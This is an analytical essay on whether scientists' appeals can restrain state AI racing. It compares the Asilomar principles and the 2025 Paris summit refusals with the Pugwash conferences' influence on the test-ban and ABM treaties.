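How much a race-avoidance norm hurts the leading state depends on its form. Suppose one country is 12 months ahead of another. If both must spend three months testing each new system, the lead stays at 12 months. If only the leader runs the tests, its lead falls to nine. A permanent cap on capability eliminates the lead, because the other country reaches the cap a year after the leader. Principle 5 of the Asilomar list resembled the testing rule much more than the cap. A realist should therefore expect a leading state to tolerate it, provided the state can verify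 whether its rivals are running the tests.

### What governments said in 2017 and 2018

China's cabinet, the State Council, issued a national AI plan in July 2017, six months after the Asilomar conference. Its drafters wanted "to build China's first-mover advantage in the development of AI" (quoted on a slide in *AGI*, Ó hÉigeartaigh's 2019 talk on racing and cooperation), and they wanted China to lead the world in AI by 2030. The plan also called for international work on AI safety and supervision, so its drafters did not treat leadership and safety as conflicting goals.

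On 1 September 2017 Vladimir Putin told Russian schoolchildren that whoever led in AI would "become the ruler of the world". He also said that he would not want anyone to have a monopoly, and that Russia would share its knowledge if it took the lead. He was not announcing a policy, and Russia had few leading AI laboratories, so his remarks are better evidence of how leaders were starting to talk about AI than of what the Russian government was going to do. By 2019, according to CNAS's *Killer Apps*, the view that whoever led in AI would rule the world was commonplace in the world's capitals.

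The US Defense Department's National Defense Strategy, published in January 2018, promised broad investment in military uses of autonomy and AI to gain a competitive advantage. It named competition between states, rather than terrorism, as the country's main security concern. It also criticised the department for being too slow because it put minimising risk above everything else. That criticism was about how the Pentagon bought equipment in general, but it is the closest any of the three statements comes to a preference for speed over caution. However, the strategy also said that success now went to the country that made better use of a technology rather than the one that developed it first, which is a reason to want good AI quickly but not necessarily before other countries.

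All three governments wanted to lead, or at least not to fall behind. But a government can want to lead and still keep to safety standards. This explanation works only if the governments also believed that the standards would keep them from leading, and the statements contain little evidence of that belief.

### Geist's case that the race had already started

Geist (2016), in *It’s already too late to stop the AI arms race*, reached a gloomy conclusion before any of these statements. He argued that AI research and defence had been connected for so long that an arms race was already well under way. A ban on autonomous weapons would not stop it, because some of the riskiest military uses of AI do not select or attack targets at all. (Software that located an enemy's missile submarines, for example, could make nuclear war more likely without firing anything.)

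Geist wanted researchers to manage the race instead. He suggested they develop a security culture, monitor new AI weapons, and prepare for Track II dialogue, meaning talks between well-connected people from rival states who attend as private individuals. He hoped this work would help make later arms-control agreements possible, so he did not think governments would refuse every limit forever.

The history supports Geist on the military's interest in AI. The Pentagon's research agency began funding the field in the 1960s. In 1983, partly in response to a Japanese project to build intelligent computers, it started Strategic Computing, a programme that spent about $1 billion over a decade. But funding research counts as racing only if each side speeds up because of the other. Strategic Computing meets that test, although the competitor was an ally with commercial aims. Geist's evidence also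 did not concern the race between developers that principle 5 was about.

Some of the people the Future of Life Institute interviewed about its principles had similar doubts. In the institute's *AI Arms Race Principle* (2017), Cornell professor Bart Selman agreed that an arms race should be avoided, but thought that whether it could be was "a much harder question". Anca Dragan, another researcher, assumed that avoiding one would take international treaties. Defense One (2018) argued that states would struggle to contain AI development because private companies led it and shared much of it openly. A government convinced by that argument might give up on a limit it would have liked, so pessimism about stopping a race is not always a sign that a government wants one.

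### When "interest" explains nothing

This explanation can easily fit any outcome, because whether a government signs a text or refuses, someone can say afterwards that it acted in its interest. The explanation is useful only if there is evidence from before the decision of what the government wanted. That evidence must be specific enough that the opposite decision would have been a surprise.

Good evidence for this explanation predates the decisions. In November 2014, two months before the Puerto Rico letter, US Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel announced an effort to preserve American military superiority through new technology, and his department soon put AI and autonomy at the centre of that effort. In Britain, ministers named AI as one of four "grand challenges" in their industrial strategy of November 2017 and promised to put the country at the forefront of the field. The House of Lords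 committee proposed its summit five months later. When ministers answered with a list of support for industry, they were pursuing the aim they had set out in that strategy.

The British evidence is not specific enough, because people would have cited the same industrial strategy to explain a decision to host a summit. Hosting one would not have taken money from the Sector Deal, and a government that wanted to be at the forefront of AI could easily have considered a summit in London useful.

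Internal documents would be the best evidence, but few are public. The closest substitute is a journalists' account of the Biden administration, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025). The journalists wrote that, whatever the president's senior officials said in public, their background conversations always came back to China, and "every risk was calculated to keep China from beating us to the AI punch". Officials choose what to tell reporters even in private, but these officials were blunter than they had been on the record.

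Yet the same administration signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023, so its wish to beat China evidently did not stop it from endorsing international cooperation on AI safety. A realist can easily explain this, since the declaration required no sacrifice. It is harder to explain why the next administration turned down a statement that also required none.

### The refusals in Paris, February 2025

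France and India chaired the third international AI summit, held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. About 60 countries, including China, signed a closing statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit*, the signatories wanted AI to be safe, open and trustworthy, opposed excessive market concentration, and called for more cooperation between governments. None of these points specifically addressed racing. The director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, complained that the statement had no tools for holding companies accountable. The United States and Britain still refused to sign it.

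The British government gave several reasons. A spokesman for Keir Starmer, the prime minister, told Computer Weekly that the government would join an initiative only if it was "in UK national interests". This is the circular argument again, because the statement does not identify those interests. According to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, the government "agreed with much" of the declaration but thought it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal well enough with national security. Twycross (2025), a minister, repeated both objections almost word for word in a letter to another member of the House of Lords that July. Officials also denied that they were following Washington. "This isn't about the US," a spokesman said in LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns*.

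An expert at the Ada Lovelace Institute told the BBC that it was hard to identify anything in the statement that the British government disagreed with. But the government's concern about security was probably at least partly sincere, since ministers renamed Britain's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute three days after the summit.

The US government did not give its reasons, according to the Law Gazette, which described the two refusals as "apparently for contrary reasons". The best clue is Vice President JD Vance's speech at the summit, in which he treated attention to safety as something that could lose a race. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," he said, as The Washington Times (2025) reported. According to DW, he also warned other governments that partnering with cheap technology from authoritarian states meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian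 master".

Vance's view had support in Washington before the refusal, so officials did not invent it as an excuse. In January President Trump had told officials to roll back policies that "act as barriers to American AI innovation", according to The Hill's *Vance rips ‘excessive’ AI regulation at Paris summit*. Two months before that, a commission that advises Congress on China had recommended that the US acquire AGI through a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

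The other three explanations do not easily explain why governments refused to sign the Paris statement. Governments had negotiated the text themselves, so nobody could dismiss it as outsiders' work. The lack of enforcement could not have put a government off either, because a signatory gave up nothing that a cheating rival could exploit. Britain's complaint about clarity sounds like an objection to an unenforceable rule, but Britain had organised and signed the equally vague Bletchley Declaration 15 months earlier, under a different prime minister.

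Low salience is no better an explanation, because leaders and ministers had travelled to Paris to discuss AI. Diplomats often sign obscure texts because refusing would cause more trouble. In front of the world's press, signing also showed companies and allies where a government stood, and the attention may have made governments more reluctant to sign.

This leaves interest as an explanation, though not necessarily an interest in racing. Jeni Tennison, who runs the nonprofit Connected by Data, thought the American refusal unsurprising because the Trump administration objected to words such as "inclusive" and "equitable". It might have refused a statement containing those words on any subject. Tennison also wondered whether the British government was trying to stay on good terms with Trump and American investors, which would be an interest in diplomacy and trade. *UK's Refusal to Sign the AI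 Action Summit Declaration* says Britain announced its AI Opportunities Action Plan a few weeks before the summit. The plan is again evidence that ministers wanted a strong AI industry, but not that they thought the statement would harm it.

The Paris summit is therefore strong evidence that governments can reject a norm that requires almost nothing of them, but weaker evidence that they do so in order to race. It is also hard for realists to explain, because America's rivalry with China was much the same in February 2025 as it had been at Bletchley. The main change was in who governed and what they believed about safety, and realists usually give such beliefs little weight.

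### How American experts made arms control an interest

Some political scientists think governments partly learn what their interests are. In the best-known study of this, *The emergence of cooperation*, Adler (1992) asked how the United States and the Soviet Union came to want the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which limited defences against nuclear missiles.

Nobody had ever fought a war in which both sides had nuclear weapons, so leaders could not learn from experience. They relied on theories and models from a network of American scientists and strategists, whose central idea was that peace is most stable when each side can retaliate after any attack, because neither then gains by striking first. Missile defence threatens this balance. A country with good defences might attack first, destroy most of its enemy's missiles on the ground and hope to stop the rest. A rival that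 feared this would want to launch early in a crisis.

On this theory, a country can be safer if its enemy's missiles can reach it. Adler noted that most senior American officers found the theories odd. They seemed to imply that the United States should perhaps not even aim its weapons at Soviet forces. Jerome Wiesner, an engineer who later advised President Kennedy, changed his mind in 1957 while directing the staff of a government study on nuclear attack. The study convinced him that no defence could really protect the American people in a full-scale nuclear war.

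Adler describes a kind of evolution in which experts produced the ideas, the American government selected them over competing ideas as a basis for negotiation, and they then spread to the Soviet Union. By 1972 the two governments had agreed to limit a weapon that many officials would once have considered clearly in their interest. Adler explicitly offered this account as an alternative to explanations based on power alone.

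Realists can reasonably reply that missile defences of the time were expensive and unreliable, so both countries were giving up something of doubtful value. *The Purposes of Arms Control* also says supporters of the ABM Treaty had several aims, including advantage. If the American government selected the experts' ideas, it may have chosen the ones that suited it. The experts' influence could also fade, as it seemed to when the United States left the treaty in 2002.

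Both accounts can be partly right. The unreliability of missile defence mattered more once officials accepted that a partial shield could be dangerous, because a government that believed a bad shield was better than none would have built one anyway. The experts changed what officials thought the weapon was for, though they did not have to overcome a vital interest.

Adler's experts were a coalition of factions that agreed on enough to oppose common rivals, so disagreements among AI researchers, like the one between Weld and Yampolskiy, need not be fatal to their efforts. Adler's experts also started with one government and didn't need equal access to Moscow at first, so the absence of Chinese and Russian contacts at Asilomar looks less damaging.

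But the nuclear experts had more time than the AI researchers had between 2015 and 2018. Thomas Schelling, an economist in the network, published a well-known essay on stabilising the nuclear balance in 1961, 11 years before the treaty. The nuclear experts also had a theory of why restraint would make the country that practised it safer. The AI researchers had no such theory, and Principle 5 is a single sentence without a supporting argument of that kind.

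By 2026 Rendall and colleagues were arguing that a race would be bad for the United States itself, for three reasons. The United States might lose to China, the race might cause a war, or the winner might lose control of an AI more capable than any government. They recommended cooperation as well as safety measures that the United States could take alone. A realist could accept all of this without caring about humanity in general, because realists expect states to fear being overtaken, attacked or displaced.

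### Maas on military AI

In *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence*, Maas (2019) drew lessons for AI weapons from nuclear history. He argued that norms supported by institutions can slow or even reverse the spread of a weapon, and that organised communities of experts can get arms control started. He therefore rejected the idea that an AI arms race must run its course, though he acknowledged important differences between nuclear weapons and AI.

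Maas's other lesson was about "normal accidents", failures that come from a system's complexity even when its operators do nothing unusual. He thought that many military uses of AI would remain prone to them, and that promises of meaningful human control were therefore largely inadequate. This knowledge could change a government's interests even without a treaty, because an expert who persuades a defence ministry that accidents are likely reduces what it expects to gain from cheating.

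*Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* (McNamara, 2024) reports that some people consider the nuclear parallel a distraction from what is new about AI. Several of the nuclear treaties have also collapsed. Nuclear strategists argued that an arsenal beyond a certain size added little security. It is much harder for AI experts to argue that more capable AI adds little, because the same systems are useful in hospitals, factories and armies.

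### Race rhetoric as a cause of racing

Governments' preferences can shift toward racing as well as toward restraint. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned about this in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), while the Asilomar principles were still new. They distinguished the dangers of an actual race, including cut corners on safety and a greater risk of conflict, from the dangers of describing AI as a race. A minister who hears that a rival is racing will probably speed up, which gives the rival's officials real evidence for their own suspicions. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh conceded that the talk also reflected real changes, such as China's ambitious goals. They wanted researchers to help find other ways of describing AI development that would encourage cooperation.

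This is a problem for the principles, two of which are titled "Race Avoidance" and "AI Arms Race". A reader who had never thought of AI as a race would have learned from those headings that other people did.

Companies have since done far more to spread the idea. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes executives and investors promoting it in newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings. The investor Marc Andreessen cited the prospect of Chinese dominance to argue against AI safety regulation. Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote the research behind the article, so it is not independent support for his earlier warning. By a hearing in May 2025, senators of both parties were saying that America had to beat China, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). Altman told the same hearing that he wanted "sensible regulation that does not slow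 us down".

The rhetoric may also be wrong about China. A critic quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* called the story of a US-China race for global dominance largely "a fiction", promoted almost entirely in the West, and thought the actual race to AGI was mostly between American companies. Rendall and colleagues concluded that China did not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. That fits China's 2017 plan, because a country can aim for the world's best AI industry without trying to build superintelligence. If these writers are right, part of Washington's interest in racing comes from a mistake about China, and better information could reduce that interest.

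Rhetoric can't be the whole cause, however. Hagel announced his programme in 2014, before most of this lobbying, and the Pentagon has wanted a technological lead over its rivals since the Cold War. Talk of a race with China was probably well received because the United States and China were already competing over trade and territory in Asia.

In *Existential Risk*, a student thesis on AI safety advocates in the United States and China from 2015 to 2024, Kalish sided mostly with the realists. Kalish found that the advocates had many features of an epistemic community but that competition between the great powers limited their influence. Yet Kalish also described the American government as receptive to safety regulation under Biden, before political divisions and pressure to deregulate took over. Competition with China continued throughout, so it can't explain the change by itself.

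The two views predict different sequences of events. If realists are right, governments will accept a limit after the balance of power or the technology has changed enough that strong states would give up little by accepting it, and experts will mostly supply the wording. If interests are partly learned, officials will change their minds first, while the weapon still looks valuable, and there will be some record of who persuaded them.

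## How Pugwash reached governments during the Cold War

Pugwash, a series of private conferences at which scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons, is the best-known place to look for such a record. No state ever joined it, but its participants claim some credit for the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 and the ABM Treaty of 1972. In both treaties, the United States and the Soviet Union accepted legal limits on their own weapons programmes, which is the fourth step of uptake. If the participants are right about either treaty, appeals with no state parties can change how states behave, and the strict form of the first explanation is wrong.

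### The Russell-Einstein Manifesto and the first conference

On 9 July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell read the Russell-Einstein Manifesto to journalists at Caxton Hall in London. Nine of its eleven signatories were Nobel laureates, including Albert Einstein, who had died that April. The manifesto warned that the hydrogen bomb had put the future of the human race in danger. It appealed to the "governments of the world" to settle their disputes peacefully and called on scientists to "assemble in conference", as Kraft and Sachse (2020) recount in *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*.

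The Russell-Einstein Manifesto named governments as part of its audience, which Asilomar principle 5 did not. But its request to governments was very general, and there is little sign that any government changed its policy because of the text alone. Its call to scientists had more effect, because Russell and his colleagues could start organising a conference themselves.

Organizing the conference took two years. Russell was fiercely anti-communist, while his main partner, the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie, was a communist, and Russell insisted that the conference had to look politically neutral. Letters asking wealthy people for money brought mostly small sums and refusals. Then Cyrus Eaton, a steel magnate, offered to pay if the scientists met at his lodge in Pugwash, a fishing village in Nova Scotia. Twenty-two scientists from ten countries, including four from the Soviet Union,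 met there in July 1957. *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* (Kraft, Nehring and Sachse, 2018) gives their aims as influencing governments, keeping scientists in contact with one another, and educating the public.

The conference depended on a government's decision from the start, because the Soviet scientists needed Moscow's permission to travel. Soviet leaders had become more open to such contacts after Stalin's death in 1953.

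### How the meetings worked

At first, a committee of five ran Pugwash: Russell, two British physicists, an American biophysicist and a Soviet physicist. They chose whom to invite, often on a colleague's recommendation. Participants circulated papers in advance and argued about them for three to five days. The committee set aside small rooms for impromptu talks and arranged picnics and concerts where people could speak more freely. Participants could not attribute remarks to one another, a rule much like the one at the Future of Life Institute's Puerto Rico conference. After each meeting, they published a general statement and passed more detailed ideas to officials privately.

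Everyone formally attended Pugwash meetings as an individual, but the Soviet authorities chose their delegates, briefed them and questioned them when they returned. Kraft and Sachse describe the senior Soviet members as part of the country's political elite, with direct links to the Kremlin. The Western founders were outsiders by comparison. Joseph Rotblat, the British physicist who ran Pugwash until 1973, had poor relations with his own government and relied on better-connected colleagues to reach it.

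After a 1960 conference in Moscow, the American and British governments began to see Pugwash as useful and to send people close to government. Henry Kissinger, Jerome Wiesner and the British defence scientist Solly Zuckerman attended. In 1967 Pugwash contacts helped to open a secret channel between the United States and North Vietnam, according to British Pugwash.

Pugwash had no state members, but it had participants whom governments had selected or trusted. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista noticed that the Soviet system's strict control had an advantage. Soviet scientists had less freedom to criticise policy than American scientists, but an idea that convinced a few senior academicians could reach the leaders quickly. American scientists could speak freely but had to compete for attention with everyone else who did.

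### Fallout and the Partial Test Ban Treaty

The American hydrogen bomb test that contaminated a Japanese fishing boat in March 1954 had the force of 15 million tonnes of TNT. About half of its radioactivity fell nearby, and the rest rose into the stratosphere and came down around the world over several years. By the end of 1962, the combined force of all nuclear tests had passed 500 million tonnes, as von Hippel (2025) noted in *The Role of Scientists in Reducing Nuclear Threats*, a talk at a Pugwash meeting in Hiroshima.

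Many scientists publicly disputed officials' claims that fallout posed little danger to health. The American chemist Linus Pauling, who had signed the manifesto, organised a petition for an international agreement to stop nuclear tests. By January 1958, when he delivered it to the United Nations, more than 9,000 scientists from dozens of countries had signed. Andrei Sakharov, who had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, raised similar objections from inside the weapons programme. Both men estimated that radioactive carbon from the tests would eventually cause millions of cancers and genetic defects. The public worried more about strontium-90, another product of the tests, especially after researchers in St Louis looked for it in baby teeth.

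Pauling's petition had no more legal force than the Asilomar principles. But he asked governments to stop one activity that anyone could recognise, and he warned people of a danger to their own children. His public campaigning did not fit well with Pugwash's private way of working. By the early 1960s the Pugwash committee regarded Pauling, and even Russell, as troublesome, and both became less involved.

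The hardest problem in the negotiations was detecting secret underground tests. An underground explosion shakes the earth much as an earthquake does, so scientists can't always tell them apart using distant instruments. The United States wanted at least eight inspections a year on Soviet territory, which Soviet leaders refused. At a Pugwash meeting in 1962, American and Soviet scientists suggested partly solving the problem with sealed "black boxes" of seismic instruments, which would record tremors inside each country without foreign staff.

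An invented example shows why the boxes could matter. In it, distant instruments pick up 20 suspicious tremors in a country each year, and one of them is a hidden test. Inspectors who may visit three sites have a 15% chance of choosing the right one, and eight visits raise the chance to 40%. If black boxes show that ten of the tremors were earthquakes, the chances double to 30% and 80%. In the earlier model of cheating, deterring a state that gives next year 0.8 times the weight of this year takes at least a 25% chance of detection. Three inspections would be enough only with the boxes.

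In December 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered President Kennedy three automatic seismic stations on Soviet soil and two or three inspections a year. So the black-box idea, or something close to it, had reached the top of the Soviet government. The Americans wanted more inspections, and the two sides never agreed on a number.

In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. Each could detect most of the banned tests from outside the others' territory, so none of them had to admit inspectors. British Pugwash credits the 1962 meeting with influencing the treaty. This is possible, but the scientists had designed the black boxes to detect underground tests, which the treaty still allowed. President Eisenhower had also already proposed a ban limited to the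 atmosphere in 1959.

The campaign against fallout explains the treaty's contents better. Governments could satisfy most of the public by moving their tests underground, and they did. Von Hippel therefore called the result an environmental treaty rather than an arms-control one. The outcome also supports the third explanation, since governments accepted only the part of the ban that they could check.

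Private scientists eventually helped monitor nuclear testing. In May 1986 the Soviet physicist Evgeny Velikhov, who had attended Pugwash conferences, invited an American environmental group to monitor a Soviet halt in testing. American seismologists set up instruments 200 kilometres from the test site in Kazakhstan, and a congressman held up their first recording in the House of Representatives. The House voted that summer to join the halt. But American tests continued until 1992, and a treaty banning all nuclear tests did not open for signing until 1996.

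### Missile defences and the ABM Treaty

The American scientists objected that a partial missile defence could tempt its owner to strike first in a crisis, the central idea of Adler's study, and that defences would speed up the arms race. For example, a country that wants 100 warheads to get past 64 interceptors that never miss needs 164 warheads. If it expects its rival to have 500 interceptors in ten years, it will plan for 600 warheads.

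The Soviet Union began deploying anti-missile interceptors around Moscow in 1962 and 1963, and eventually built 64. The United States responded by developing missiles that each carried several warheads, which added thousands of warheads to its arsenal.

The Americans who made these arguments already knew one another well. *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War* (Evangelista 2023) lists Thomas Schelling, Wiesner, Kissinger and the chemist Paul Doty among the participants in a Harvard-MIT seminar on arms control around 1960. Doty then co-chaired the Soviet-American Disarmament Study Group, an offshoot of Pugwash that met after the main conferences from 1961 to 1975. Only Americans and Soviets took part, so the group could return to the same disagreement year after year.

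The most important person the Americans persuaded was Doty's Soviet co-chair, Mikhail Millionshchikov, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. He argued for Soviet missile defences at a Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India, in 1964. He later recorded that he had privately changed his mind at another Pugwash meeting that year, but he did not oppose missile defences in public until a conference in Sochi in 1969.

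It is less clear how the argument got from the scientists to the Soviet leadership. Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the main study of the subject, describes several possible routes. Some scientists knew the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, or his prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, and others worked under academicians the leaders respected. At a 1967 conference, one Soviet scientist spoke in favour of limiting missile defences and a Soviet military official spoke against it, and the leaders learned of the disagreement. Soviet officials sat in on a meeting of the bilateral group that December. But very little evidence survives of what any scientist said to Brezhnev or Kosygin.

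American officials also made the case directly. At a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967, President Johnson and his defence secretary urged Kosygin to limit missile defences, and Kosygin rejected the idea. Soviet leaders apparently remained unconvinced three years after Millionshchikov had changed his mind. Formal talks began in Helsinki in November 1969, a month after Millionshchikov's speech in Sochi.

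By then, missile defence was also losing support in the United States. In 1967 Richard Nixon, preparing to run for president, accused the government of letting the country fall behind in missile defence, and Johnson responded by launching a national system. The army planned to put the interceptors in the suburbs of large cities. Each would carry a nuclear warhead, some as powerful as 300 Hiroshima bombs, and nearby residents objected strongly. Von Hippel argued that Congress started listening to the system's scientific critics only after this public opposition began. Support fell so far that Nixon, as president, had to trade the system for limits on the Soviet one.

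Most of the suburban protesters probably cared less about the nuclear balance than about living next to a hydrogen bomb, but they still helped the arms controllers. Local opposition to data centres could have a similar effect on AI.

The treaty of May 1972 allowed each country two defended sites, and an amendment two years later reduced this to one, so neither country could protect its whole territory.

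### How much credit Pugwash deserves

In a September 1972 draft report that Evangelista found in the Academy's archive, Millionshchikov wrote that governments had examined several proposals discussed at Pugwash and used them in working out treaties. He listed six agreements, including the test ban, the ABM Treaty and the treaties on nuclear proliferation and biological weapons.

The report was an internal document, and the Academy leaders who read it were well placed to notice a wild exaggeration. But Millionshchikov was also trying to justify continued government support for Pugwash (Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues, 2019, *Article Review Forum No. 852*). This gave him a good reason to link its conferences to as many treaties as he could.

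Politicians and negotiators also testified to Pugwash's influence. Karnofsky (2019), in *History of Philanthropy Literature Review*, summarised Paul Rubinson's survey of the historical research. It cites people closely involved in both sets of negotiations who credited Pugwash directly. Mikhail Gorbachev told Rotblat that Pugwash scientists had been crucial in shaping his views against nuclear weapons. Negotiators had less reason than Millionshchikov to exaggerate, although Gorbachev may partly have been being polite to Rotblat. Karnofsky found the case for Pugwash's influence fairly strong, but acknowledged that he had not seen a detailed study of its impact.

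Such a study would be difficult, and Rubinson (2019), in *Pugwash literature review*, identified the private nature of the conferences and the lack of an institutional archive as obstacles. Participants preferred to discuss sensitive matters in person or by telephone, and the committee's minutes are often little more than an agenda. Many government files are still secret. Evangelista did gain access to the archives of the Soviet Academy, the Communist Party's Central Committee and the Foreign Ministry, so his account rests on more than participants' memories. The gaps in the records make it hard to prove that scientists persuaded the leaders, but they are also poor evidence that the scientists failed, since even successful persuasion would have left little trace.

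Kraft and Sachse, who wanted historians to worry less about influence in the narrow sense, reasonably suggested that Pugwash's long survival is a sign of its usefulness. But governments could have found it useful for propaganda or for collecting intelligence, and neither use would show that Pugwash changed their policies.

The main uncertainty is what Soviet leaders would have done without Pugwash. By 1970 their technical advisers may have concluded that missile defences wouldn't work. If so, the leaders gave up little in return for better relations with Washington and would probably have signed anyway. If the advisers were still optimistic, the leaders gave up something they thought valuable, and the scientists' argument is the best explanation of why. The surviving evidence fits either case. Even in the second case, Soviet leaders had heard the same argument from American officials, though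 they may have trusted their own scientists more.

The claim that Pugwash "caused" the treaty can mean that the treaty depended on Pugwash or only that Pugwash made it more likely. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the treaty had a 60% chance without Pugwash and an 80% chance with it. Out of 100 such histories with Pugwash, 80 would end in a treaty, and 60 of those would have done so anyway. Pugwash would then have been necessary in only a quarter of its apparent successes, though raising the probability by 20 percentage points would still be a remarkable result for a group of that size. Nobody has good estimates of the real numbers. People also choose to study Pugwash partly because its story ended in treaties, so its record is weak evidence of how often such efforts work.

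Other causes clearly mattered too. Evangelista himself lists the rough equality of the two arsenals, the cost of the arms race and fear of nuclear war, especially in the Soviet Union. Cameron (2020) argued in *What History Can Teach* that the superpowers pursued Cold War arms control both to stabilize the nuclear balance and to contain challenges to their joint dominance of world politics. A realist would prefer that explanation because it does not require anyone to have changed their mind about missile defence.

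Pugwash and the meetings it led to very probably changed the views of important Soviet scientists, and may well have made the ABM Treaty more likely. For the test ban, the private meetings seem to have mattered less than the public campaign. This makes the strict form of the first explanation doubtful. The looser form, that official involvement helps, fits the evidence better, because the scientists who mattered most in Moscow were people the Soviet state had chosen to send.

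### Whether Pugwash served Soviet ends

Pugwash was useful because of its closeness to the Soviet state, which also made it suspect. In 1961 a US Senate subcommittee on internal security published a staff analysis of the conferences, and critics called Pugwash a communist front. Soviet hawks accused it of serving Western imperialism.

The Western critics had some grounds for their criticism. Moscow hoped to use the conferences to promote its foreign policy and at first tried to dictate what its delegates said. Joliot-Curie had led an international federation of scientists that opposed American nuclear weapons but not Soviet ones. Eaton, who paid for the first meeting, was a friend of Khrushchev and accepted the Lenin Peace Prize in 1960. The committee broke with him to protect its reputation and was short of money for years afterwards. The American group thought it needed $50,000 in 1963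 (about $500,000 in today's money) but in most years had roughly half that.

On missile defence, though, it was mainly the Americans who influenced the Soviets. Soviet scientists accepted an American argument that their own delegation's leader had at first opposed. American participants also had government ties, and some stayed in close contact with the White House. The suspicion seems fair about what Moscow wanted from Pugwash, but it fits poorly with what happened on missile defence.

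### What Pugwash did not achieve

Russell and Einstein had wanted to end the arms race, and the conferences fell far short of that goal. Their delegates did not all share it. Japanese participants wanted to abolish nuclear weapons, but in the 1960s the American and Soviet delegates took deterrence as their starting point, according to the historian John Krige in the review forum with Evangelista. Accepting deterrence probably made it easier for them to talk to their governments, but it meant giving up the most ambitious demand.

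The world's stock of warheads kept growing until 1986. The ABM Treaty removed one reason to build more, but the Soviet arsenal still grew quickly, and the United States kept the multiple-warhead missiles it had developed to overwhelm Moscow's defences. Governments had agreed to restrict missile defences that might not have worked and to stop testing nuclear weapons in the air their own citizens breathed. A race-avoidance norm requires more of governments if the technology works well and the people who would suffer from a race don't yet notice any harm.

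### What the AI researchers lacked

The table compares Pugwash with the researchers behind the race-avoidance norms.

| | Pugwash and its offshoots | AI researchers, 2015 to 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Contact with the rival state | Four Soviet scientists at the first meeting; regular bilateral meetings from 1961 | One Chinese employer and no Russian one on the 2017 Asilomar programme |
| Route to the rival's leaders | Soviet academicians with links to the Kremlin | None apparent |
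| Specific limit for states | A ban on tests; limits on missile defences | None on racing to build more capable AI |
| Public concern | Fallout; nuclear interceptors near homes | Little concern about racing |
| Money | US group: roughly $25,000 in most years of the mid-1960s | $10 million for research grants from one donor in 2015 |
| Time | 15 years from the first conference to the ABM Treaty | Just over three years from the Puerto Rico letter to the OpenAI Charter |

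The AI researchers had far more money than Pugwash, even after adjusting for inflation, and good access to Western officials. Their biggest disadvantage was probably that they had nobody like Millionshchikov. They had no obvious way to get their arguments to the leadership in Beijing, so American officials could reply that holding back would only help China.

They also had less specific proposals to make to such a person. Doty could ask Millionshchikov to support a limit on a particular weapon and explain why the limit would make the Soviet Union safer. A Chinese scientist who read principle 5 and fully agreed with it would still not have known what to ask the Chinese government to do.

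We should judge the AI researchers more leniently because they have had less time. In 1960, three years after its first conference, Pugwash had not produced a treaty either, and anyone who judged it then would have called it a failure. On the same timetable, counting from Asilomar in 2017, the AI researchers' equivalent of the 1972 ABM Treaty would be due in 2032. But Pugwash had spent its first three years meeting repeatedly with the same Soviet scientists, and holding conferences mostly with Americans and Europeans does not build up to a treaty in the same way.

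### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

A method that worked for nuclear weapons may not work for AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The most commonly mentioned differences are that AI is software rather than a physical material, private companies dominate its development, it changes very fast, and compliance is hard to verify. AI has also had no event like the bombing of Hiroshima to make governments agree on how serious the danger is.

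Private ownership of AI changes whom scientists have to persuade. In 1963 a handful of governments owned every nuclear weapon, so a few leaders could decide to stop the tests. An American president who wanted to slow AI development today would have to restrain several companies as well as the government's own agencies. But the protests at Google showed that researchers at these companies have a kind of direct influence that Rotblat never had over a weapons laboratory.

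The speed of AI development is a greater difficulty for anyone who wants to copy Pugwash. Interceptors took years to build, and a Soviet system of the early 1960s still posed much the same problem in 1972, so Doty's group had time to spend five years on one argument. AI researchers who took that long might design a good limit for systems that nobody uses any more.

Some authors Hatz reviewed are more hopeful about verification. One argued in 2023 that checking an AI treaty could become about as manageable as checking nuclear ones if states focus on chips and develop the methods in advance. Those methods would be the modern counterpart of the black box, and the history of the test ban suggests that they should come early. The scientists proposed their boxes in 1962, when the talks were already stuck on inspections. A 1974 treaty limited the size of underground tests, but a complete ban did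 not open for signing until 1996.

Evangelista doubted that the method would transfer easily to China, even for nuclear weapons. The Soviet economy was smaller than the American one and in relative decline from the 1970s, which gave Moscow a reason to save money on arms. China's economy, by contrast, has been growing relative to America's. Chinese and American scientists also have many more ways to meet than Soviet and American scientists did during the Cold War, so a private conference is less special. It is also uncertain whether Chinese scientists have the access to their leaders that Soviet academicians had, or whether those leaders could follow their advice if the military objected.

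Hatz nevertheless thought the comparison useful, because a nuclear policy that would fail for AI can show how AI differs. One example is the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put atomic energy under international control. According to one study in the review, the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to lock in American dominance. According to the same study, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after the two superpowers were vulnerable to each other and saw a shared interest in keeping other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. The United States and China have no comparable understanding of what a stable balance in AI would look like. Pugwash participants helped spread such an understanding of nuclear weapons, but only after American strategists had worked out the theory.

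## Other scientists' appeals that governments adopted or ignored

Pugwash can claim some success, so a fair test of the four explanations must also include appeals that failed. The table lists five other appeals and what each would have required the state to give up.

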